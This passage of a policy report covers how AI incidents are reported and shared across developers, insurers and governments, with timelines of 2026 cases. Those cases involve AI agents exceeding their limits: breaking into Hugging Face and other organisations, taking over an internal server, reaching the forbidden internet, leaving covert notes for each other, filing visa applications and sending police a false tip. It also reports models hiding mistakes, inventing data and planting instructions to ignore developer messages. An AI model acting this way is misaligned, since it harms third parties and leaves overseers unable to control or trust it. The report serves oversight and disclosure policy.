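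Near misses are probably the best argument for SAFE. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs explains that existing systems for disclosing software vulnerabilities don't suit agents, because when an agent uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to number. An agent that tests a boundary and fails doesn't make the news either, so other companies that run similar agents would learn about it only if an exchange collected such cases.

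### OpenAI's rules for publishing its own incidents

A developer can also publish its incidents publicly. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted for this on 16 September 2026. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve third parties, take longer. Legal or security obligations can delay publication on any track, though OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating.

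OpenAI would publish sooner than SAFE's 30 days on the two faster tracks. But it is slowest when an agent has affected an outsider, the case in which SAFE is most demanding. OpenAI also has not set a deadline for direct notice. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, an executive promised to alert affected organisations immediately once the company is confident it has identified an incident. He said governments disagree about how much analysis they want first. OpenAI lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named, and otherwise publishes a general account.

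The first six disclosures also covered events that SAFE might miss. In one, a model's summaries of its own work included instructions to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, models in supposedly separate training runs exchanged answers through an internal software store. In a third, models hid mistakes and invented missing data. None of these events reached an outside system, so they don't obviously meet SAFE's main conditions, although its rule on near misses might cover some of them.

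The other three are closer to SAFE's subject. Models uploaded data and an image to public file hosts, and a group of agents put a workbook on public hosting services despite instructions to use local files. Another model searched public code for exposed access keys. SAFE might require reports on them, depending on whether the files were confidential and whether the model used any key it found.

Because OpenAI discloses incidents publicly, copying them to a shared pool takes very little work: the custodian can take the text from OpenAI's website. The weakness is that OpenAI decides what counts as an incident. Under this procedure, an employee overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership but not to anyone outside the company. The earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

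Eleven months is long even for this industry. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time between an agent's first action and disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The true delay is probably longer, because the ledger omits incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. But the 70 days include the time before anyone noticed, so a company with poor monitoring could meet every SAFE deadline and still take longer than the median.

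Of the 59 disclosures, only about 14 (24%) fully explained the root cause and about 7 (12%) gave the exact model and version, so an engineer at another company could seldom have checked for the same fault. SAFE's list of evidence covers much of what is missing, but members would keep that evidence and send a confidential report, so the public accounts might not improve much.

### Existing schemes and a planned centre in the United States

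MITRE, the non-profit that also holds the airlines' pooled safety data, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Companies submit incidents involving their AI systems, and MITRE protects their identities and shares anonymised data with a group of trusted contributors. Submitting an incident makes an organisation a candidate for membership, which is a mild contribution rule. The scheme grew out of MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so it is better suited to reports of stolen or manipulated models than to reports of agents that go beyond their task.

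The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, like those that other industries already have. The centre was still only a plan when *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) listed a long-term reauthorisation of CISA as a step that would make it possible. NIST is pursuing a smaller version. It plans a community to exchange lessons on managing AI incidents, as MeriTalk reports, and a task group on containing agents. More than 400 people joined the workshop that led to these plans, but the community would be a discussion group, and somebody would still have to receive and check incident reports.

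### Insurers as collectors

Companies have a much stronger reason to report incidents to their insurers than to a voluntary exchange, because an insurer won't pay for an incident it doesn't know about. Insurers can also demand details, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. These reports could give insurers better records than any voluntary exchange has.

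An insurer might then keep those records to itself, since loss data helps it set prices and choose customers. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database instead, like one the industry already has for cyber claims. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

Three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, so one fault can hurt many companies at once. Insurers may miss such a fault if they don't pool their records. Suppose a faulty update causes five similar losses in a month. One insurer with all five claims would probably notice the pattern, but if five insurers had one claim each, they might all treat it as a customer's bad luck.

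Trout and colleagues argue that sharing private data is in insurers' own interest because the data will soon lose its value. They cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, a year-old claim involves an agent that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can. An insurer gives up little by sharing such data, but an old claims database would also be less useful to everyone else.

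Insurers also miss some incidents. Most AI risk falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, so an insurer may pay for an incident without recording that an agent caused it. Near misses rarely lead to claims. Several of the report's contributors work for insurers, and its lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so they have an interest in giving insurers a central role. Even so, insurers could supply an independent list that would help a custodian estimate how many incidents developers never report.

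### How experts rank incident sharing

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts in structured interviews what would do most to improve AI security, then refined the results at a workshop with participants from several sectors. The experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. It came sixth in cost-effectiveness, where an open collection of security guidance came first. That makes sense because such a collection doesn't require anyone to reveal a failure.

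The sample is small and was not randomly selected from the field. A few different participants could easily have changed the order of items ranked next to each other. Staff of Irregular, a company that tests AI models, helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, including standards for adversarial testing, which ranked second in cost-effectiveness. RAND, whose researchers co-wrote the paper, had independent reviewers check for bias. The conflict is less direct for incident sharing, though Irregular was also the evaluation partner in Anthropic's break-ins and so has a stake in who receives such reports.

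The ranked category is also broad. It includes threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons shared among AI companies, other industries and government, so experts who wanted a single shared database and experts who wanted better private channels could both have ranked it near the top.

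## Reporting to governments: duties, liability relief and the US-China channel

Governments can require developers to submit reports, which an industry exchange can only request. California and the European Union already require them for the most capable models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. A reporting law can help a shared database by making developers write reports they would otherwise have skipped, but other developers benefit only if the government releases what it learns.

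### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute counts four kinds of event as critical:

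- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

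A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

GovAI reports that California officials said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The decision is easy to understand for the first three categories, since nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The fourth is less clear-cut because it requires no injury, but the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that the episode raised the risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition.

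New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. The two measures will therefore produce faster reports of the same rare events.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives firmer deadlines for the first report:

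- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm.

Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code seems to treat some cybersecurity breaches as serious in themselves, while the Act defines serious incidents by their consequences. Fischer and Presta say the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside the Act's definition. Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

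OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Another developer's lawyers could conclude that reporting a doubtful case invites an investigation. This is only one case, though, and the attack was public, so OpenAI could hardly have avoided attention by not reporting it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
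|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Would the Hugging Face attack count? | No, according to state officials | Probably not | Disputed |
| What other developers receive | A yearly anonymised summary | A yearly report from a state office | Nothing routinely |

### Whether the reports reach other developers

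SB 53 does provide a way to share lessons from incidents reported to the government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise public safety or cybersecurity. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, she said a new office in the state's financial regulator would also report annually.

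These summaries are unlikely to teach developers much. If no breakout meets the threshold, California will have no breakouts to summarise. If only two or three do, the office will have to be vague to avoid revealing whose agents were involved. A summary could also arrive a year after the incident, when many developers would have replaced the model.

The European reports are confidential, and GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The EU also does not require an independent outside investigation. The AI Office could still warn other developers informally, but those developers can't count on a warning.

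### Washington's demand and its offer

No federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own.

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not specify a penalty.

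At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process. Stan writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules.

In practices published the next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA invite developers to send reports to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These practices are also voluntary. NIST would be a more natural custodian of the reports than the NSA because, like NASA, it imposes no penalties. The NSA collects intelligence, so it may be less willing to publish what it learns.

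On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, said that a timely reporting process was a central priority. MeriTalk reports that the Force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. The demand for immediate disclosure was therefore a political warning not backed by a clear legal duty. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027.

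In November the Force also offered developers an incentive. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a White House meeting on 12 November that Semafor had covered earlier. Officials recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They argued that existing standards for taking action might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

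This advice is not binding either. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (CNA) describes the Force as a group of advisers, and each agency can decide whether to follow its recommendation. An agency that follows it still can't stop a state attorney general, a European regulator or a private plaintiff from acting.

It's also unclear what the 12 months would cover. If an agency promised never to penalise an incident reported during the year, a report filed in the last week would get lasting protection. If the agency only suspended enforcement until November 2027, a developer that reported in October might be protected for only a few weeks, so a cautious company would want the first kind of promise in writing.

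### Who would get the relief?

Accounts of the November meeting differ on who would benefit from the advice. Eastland, citing an unnamed official, describes it as an incentive for AI companies to report critical incidents. But CNA reports an official statement about encouraging critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Michael's progress on standards for AI developers was a separate item in that statement.

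Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. It quotes a reference to organisations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place", which describes the victim of an attack much better than the developer whose agent carried it out. Both accounts suggest that the relief is at least partly, and perhaps only, for victims.

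Liability relief for victims could still help a shared database. If a hospital or bank can report an intrusion without risking a fine for weak security, it can add to the independent list that a custodian needs to estimate how many incidents developers never report. But the relief would give developers no new reason to report incidents that no victim has noticed.

A mandatory version of such a list may arrive in 2027. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The final rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that it will take effect in early 2027 and cover most companies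 above the small-business limit in 16 sectors.

The duty to report falls on the organisation that experiences the incident. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank would report it, and the developer might have no duty to do so. The bank may not know that an AI was responsible, so CISA could receive the report without recognising it as an AI incident.

### The protections a pool needs

Developers have four main legal worries about reporting: a regulator could penalise them, a plaintiff could use the report in a lawsuit, a journalist or rival could obtain it through a public-records request, and antitrust authorities could object to competitors exchanging information. Existing protections cover some of these risks better than others.

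The Force is poorly placed to promise immunity from penalties. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which had threatened legal action against AI companies weeks before the November advice. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force on AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that this task force will organise criminal and civil enforcement and be the department's main contact with the Force. AI developers could distrust an advisory body so close to two enforcement agencies, as pilots distrusted the FAA's own programme.

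Immunity also offers developers little as long as few penalties clearly apply to break-ins by AI agents, but that could change quickly. Jay Clayton has said that if a company's product hacks a website, "you are responsible".

The 2022 Act addresses the second worry, private lawsuits. A plaintiff can't use a report to CISA as evidence or obtain documents that the company created solely to prepare it, but can still obtain the company's logs and other ordinary records. A shared AI database needs a similar rule, because it protects candid explanations without hiding the facts. However, an account that a developer also wrote for an affected customer might fail the "solely" test, just as hospitals lost protection for reports that served two purposes.

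Public-records requests are easier to deal with. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, but officials and courts decide case by case what qualifies. A developer sending a voluntary report to NIST could be more certain that it would stay confidential if a statute specifically exempted such reports.

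American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging incident reports is not illegal in itself, but even an agreement to stop using an unsafe test environment could look like a joint limit on output if it slowed everyone's releases. A pool's custodian can reduce this risk by removing prices, customer names and release dates before members read the reports. Two developers who share reports directly have no custodian to do this, so antitrust law gives them some reason to prefer a well-run pool.

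### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already offers most of these protections for information about cyber threats. Companies can share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government. The Act shields them from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts it from antitrust law, and keeps what they send to the government out of public-records releases. Government bodies can't use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities.

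The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says these protections fuelled the growth of the industry centres where companies exchange threat information. It also notes that the protections are stronger for information sent through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security. Although the law also protects sharing with competitors, this difference could lead a cautious company to report only to the government.

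The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026. It has already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). As of late November, Congress had not agreed on a longer extension.

The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision, but the Senate had not begun floor debate on its own bill after a procedural vote failed in July. Another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on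 speech.

If the Act lapsed, it would still protect reports that companies had already shared, but protection for new reports would be uncertain. Congress renews the Act for a few months at a time, so a company that wants to join a pool for many years can't easily rely on it.

Whether the Act covers a model's own misbehaviour depends on what the model did. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or the information on it. This definition does not require a human attacker. If an agent exploits a flaw in a third party's server, the Act probably covers an account of the flaw, the method and the resulting damage.

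Other incidents probably don't. A model that hides its mistakes from its developer may not threaten any computer system. Anthropic's visa applications are an intermediate case, because the model used a public form for the wrong purpose but did not compromise the department's systems. National Law Review distinguishes ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. The two overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's computer.

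Even when there is overlap, the Act may protect only part of the report. The network address that the agent used and the flaw that it exploited look like threat indicators. An explanation of how training encouraged the model to ignore its limits may not qualify, though other developers need it most. The Act also protects only the sharing, so a victim could still sue over damage from the break-in.

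The House bill would add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity purposes. This language seems to concern defensive tools, so it might not settle how the law treats a failed agent. Congress could settle this by adding control incidents and near misses to the information companies may share under the Act.

### Could a government channel drain the pool?

In the earlier worked example, developer A has 10 incident reports of its own and can read 18 from other developers if it files all 10 in the pool. Filing a report takes 1 unit of effort, and reading a useful new one is worth 1 unit. Suppose A must also report its 10 incidents to a government, which passes on half of the reports it receives from the others. The pool then offers A only 9 useful reports that it would not otherwise see. If A has to write new reports for the pool, the effort of 10 units exceeds the benefit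 of 9, so A leaves.

If A can copy its government reports to the pool for 0.5 each, it gains 4 and stays. But if the government's legal protection doesn't cover the copies, an expected legal cost of 0.5 per copy from lawsuits would turn the gain back into a loss of 1, and A would leave. In this example, the effect of a reporting duty on the pool depends on how the law treats the copies.

Protecting only reports to the government does not always displace reports to the pool, though. If A would have stayed out of the pool anyway for fear of lawsuits, its government report is additional, not diverted. Detecting displacement would require finding developers that contributed to a pool and then stopped after the government offered them better protection. No such case is known among AI developers.

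Reporting deadlines can also discourage sharing. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that describes a borderline event to a pool creates a record that it knew about the event by that date. If it did not report the event to the state in time, and the state later decides that the event was reportable, that record proves the developer missed the deadline. This gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's claim that reporting duties can discourage voluntary sharing. Treating a timely report to an approved pool as notice to the government would remove the problem.

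However, a duty to report can also supply a shared database with incidents, as nuclear operators' reports to their regulator did for INPO. Similarly, the 2022 Act requires CISA to publish aggregated, anonymised findings from cyber incident reports every quarter. But aggregated findings could leave out the technical detail that engineers need, as the hospitals' national network often does.

The government already runs another exchange for closely related information. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that advanced AI models discover. When an agent escapes by exploiting a software flaw, Gold Eagle could receive a report of the flaw and get it repaired. It has no evident role in finding out why the agent tried to escape, so developers would still need somewhere to report that information.

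### GovAI's proposals

GovAI wants governments to change both what developers report and what happens afterwards. It makes seven proposals:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
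5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbour arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that lessons reach the whole industry.

The first two would probably increase the number of reports the most. Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training or evaluation, and few caused the kind of harm that triggers reporting under the state laws. But a duty to report near misses would need a threshold, as a pool does, or an agency could receive more reports than it can handle.

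Better attribution would help affected companies, which often can't tell whose agent has entered their systems. It would also let a custodian match a victim's report with a developer's. But it would reduce anonymity inside a pool, since a member could compare a de-identified report with a public account that names the developer.

The safe harbour may conflict with the independent investigations, because a developer will be less candid if its early report can trigger an investigation that produces evidence for a lawsuit. The ROOT CAUSE Act, proposed in Congress, could limit this conflict. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, a board within CISA would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

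The board would open an investigation only after a majority vote, so it would probably examine a few large cases and leave near misses to others. The bill is also only a proposal. But protecting the findings of an investigation seems easier to defend than granting immunity for the incident, because victims could still bring a claim using other evidence.

GovAI's last proposal matters most to a shared database. The first five could produce excellent reports that stay in government files, and a safe harbour alone would not get them released. An agency could publish the lessons itself or send de-identified reports to an independent custodian. A custodian with experience of training and testing agents would probably preserve more of the useful detail.

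### What the US-China channel can carry

In September 2026, after talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a government-to-government channel for AI incidents. Neither government trains most of its country's leading models, so each can pass on only what it has learned from its own companies, from victims or from intelligence.

Suppose American developers have 100 serious incidents in a year. They detect 60 and report half of those to Washington, and American officials agree to tell Beijing about a fifth of the reports. The channel then carries six incidents. If developers reported every incident they detected and officials still shared a fifth, it would carry 12. Better domestic reporting is therefore a relatively simple way to make the channel more useful, because it requires no change to the agreement between the two governments.

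The two governments may also collect reports of different kinds of incidents. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report more serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, while reporting control incidents to the US government remains voluntary. It is unclear whether the Chinese rules would cover an agent that departs from its task without damaging a network. If each side shares only the incidents that meet its own definitions, officials may mistake a difference in reporting rules for a difference in the safety of the two countries' systems.

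Through a US-China channel, an American developer would report an incident to the US government, which would tell the Chinese government, and Chinese officials would then decide which of their companies to inform. Each government has reasons to remove details. An explanation of how an agent escaped might reveal how a leading company trains its models, and it could also describe a method of attack. The report that reaches a Chinese developer might therefore contain little more than a warning.

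The US-China channel probably won't draw many reports away from a shared database, because developers can't report through the channel themselves. But a company that suspects its report will reach Chinese competitors may tell Washington less, and any shared database that relies on government reports would then receive less too. Washington could reduce this fear by promising to pass on only what Beijing needs to protect affected systems, unless the developer agrees to share more.

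Even a brief warning would be useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the intrusion might look like an attack by the US government. Washington could quickly tell Beijing which agent was responsible, which systems it had entered, and that its operator was shutting it down. Beijing would have good reason to doubt this unless Washington could support it with logs, which the developer would first have to preserve and hand over.

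## Who was told, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

Developers sent many direct notices about AI incidents in 2026. The companies, police and governments involved have published enough dates to trace who was told, and when, in six cases, and to look for signs that a direct notice replaced a shared report. In the table, "not known" means that none of the accounts cited below gives the answer.

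| Incident | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Notice to a government | Notice to other developers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take control of its internal software server | 26 June to 4 July | First alert 27 June; takeover found 5 July | JFrog, the software's maker, 6 July | Not known | Not known | August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Alert 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, date not known | Not known | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July |
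| OpenAI's model opens non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | The same email, since a government agency runs the portal | Not known | Late September, by the prime minister |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still out of reach on 30 July | Not known | Not known | 30 July |
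| Anthropic's model files visa applications | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | White House, 9 October | Not known | 9 October |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | White House, 9 October | Not known | 9 October |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents reached Hugging Face. According to the company's technical report, OpenAI kept its test machines apart from each other and let agents fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory, a JFrog program. In May, agents began leaving each other notes on the server. OpenAI writes that by 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden, and that an internal team noticed the notes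 and the internet access at about that time.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The server went down late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents were back on the internet, and they later exploited a different, previously unknown flaw.

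OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise at the time that agents had built a message board, or why their communication mattered. Some staff had therefore seen something in May that those leaders still didn't know about in July. A database that accepts only reports approved by management would probably have received nothing about it, but one that also accepts reports from individual engineers, as NASA's does from pilots, might have received a report in May.

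The notice to JFrog helped more than one company, because fixing Artifactory protects everyone who runs it. But a vulnerability report mainly describes a software flaw. Other developers also needed to know that agents on separate machines had found each other and worked together, which the public learned only in August.

Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, as Willison points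 out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they needed direct contact to combine it. A de-identified entry in a shared database would have omitted the server's name, one of the details that connected the two investigations.

### Delay before detection and delay after it

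A developer's report may be late because the developer was slow to detect the incident or slow to tell anyone. In four cases, the published dates show roughly how much of the delay came from each.

| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
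| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days |

The ranges appear where sources give only a month for a date. For Hugging Face, the detection date is the day OpenAI connected its own alert with the attack.

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). By the police's dates, the delay was 81 days, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72, so even a call made immediately on discovery would have come more than ten weeks after the tip. The police had not raised the alarm either, because their system had flagged the tip as spam.

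Late notice was a bigger part of the problem in Australia. OpenAI learned in August that its model had opened non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June, but it didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The government was therefore told 84 days after the incident, and between 10 and 40 of those days passed after OpenAI learned of it.

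OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to give notice with partial information, and to use the right channels so that several parts of a government hear about it. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

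*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well. A direct notice is delayed if the recipient is slow to read it, and a developer whose agent has unintentionally entered an unfamiliar organisation's system may not know whom to contact. A custodian could help by keeping a list of incident contacts at government agencies and large companies, including those that have never filed a report.

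All of these figures depend on when a company says it detected the incident. Members of Congress have asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its evaluation partner, Irregular, saw unexpected outbound network traffic before 23 July, when Anthropic began its search. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that Anthropic had not answered the question the first time. If anyone did, part of the delay that the table counts as detection time was slow reporting inside one of the two companies.

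Once a developer has discovered its first incident and filed it in a shared database, the next developer can use the report to learn what to look for. The database can't speed up the first developer's discovery, because there is nothing to file until then.

### One disclosure leads to another search

Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July prompted it to search its own test records. It began the search on 23 July, found its three break-ins on Friday 24 July and sent notices on Monday 27 July. Evidence of the earliest break-in had been in its transcripts since April. When Anthropic published its findings, it encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

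According to Tom's Hardware, Google has since confirmed a report that its Gemini models hacked three companies earlier in the year. It is unclear from that brief account whether a rival's disclosure led to the discovery. Meta has also disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents.

OpenAI searched its own records too, and found the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025. Information Age reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, about six days of searching cost as much as a year's pay for the ten analysts in the earlier estimate for SAFE. An accurate description of another developer's findings could save a good deal of this money if it let the searchers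 start in the right place.

Rivals can also use a disclosure to design tests. After its own incidents, Anthropic built evaluations that recreated cybersecurity incidents at other companies, including a situation inspired by parts of the Hugging Face attack, and measured how often its own models behaved the same way. A shared database should produce this kind of learning, but here a public account was enough. However, building the test required technical detail that many short public notices leave out.

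Outsiders found some incidents before the developer disclosed them. In early September, researchers and journalists reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into a message board, and OpenAI then committed to regular disclosures (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Six independent investigators then helped Reuters identify ten more websites that the agents had used similarly, according to ITPro. These included a teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers. Transluce, an AI research lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, The Insider reports in *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

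Because OpenAI reviews the most serious effects on third parties first, the owner of a small website could wait a long time for a notice. Public traces let outsiders find such cases sooner, but not incidents that took place entirely inside a developer's network.

### Evaluators that serve several developers

All four of Anthropic's known break-ins, including the one from January that Anthropic missed in its first search, happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Neither company knew until the July search that these tests had an open internet connection.

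Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and says it notified Irregular on 27 July, the same day as the affected organisations. If another developer was using the same set-up, those four days mattered, because Irregular was best placed to warn it. An evaluator knows which clients run which tests, and Irregular could also send the repair without saying whose model had exposed the fault. Anthropic could have posted a warning to a shared database instead, but it would have had to describe the set-up well enough for Irregular's other clients to recognise it.

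An evaluator with several clients therefore acts as a small pool of incident information. If the same evaluator tested Google's and Meta's models, those cases would be a good way to check how well this works. An investigator would need to know when the evaluator first learned of an open connection and when it told each of its other clients. If the warning reached all of them within a day, the direct channel worked better than most databases could. If each client heard only about its own models, the evaluator didn't pass on information that could have prevented later break-ins.

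Contracts could easily produce the second outcome. A developer may forbid its evaluator to discuss a test with anyone else, and an evaluator may not want to tell its other customers about its own mistake. A clause requiring the evaluator to warn all clients about a fault in a shared environment, without naming the developer, would deal with the first problem and perhaps the second.

Government evaluators have more freedom to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported an incident from its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts as well. Because the evaluator reported the incident, the public didn't depend on Anthropic's own search to learn of it.

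### What METR received and what it could publish

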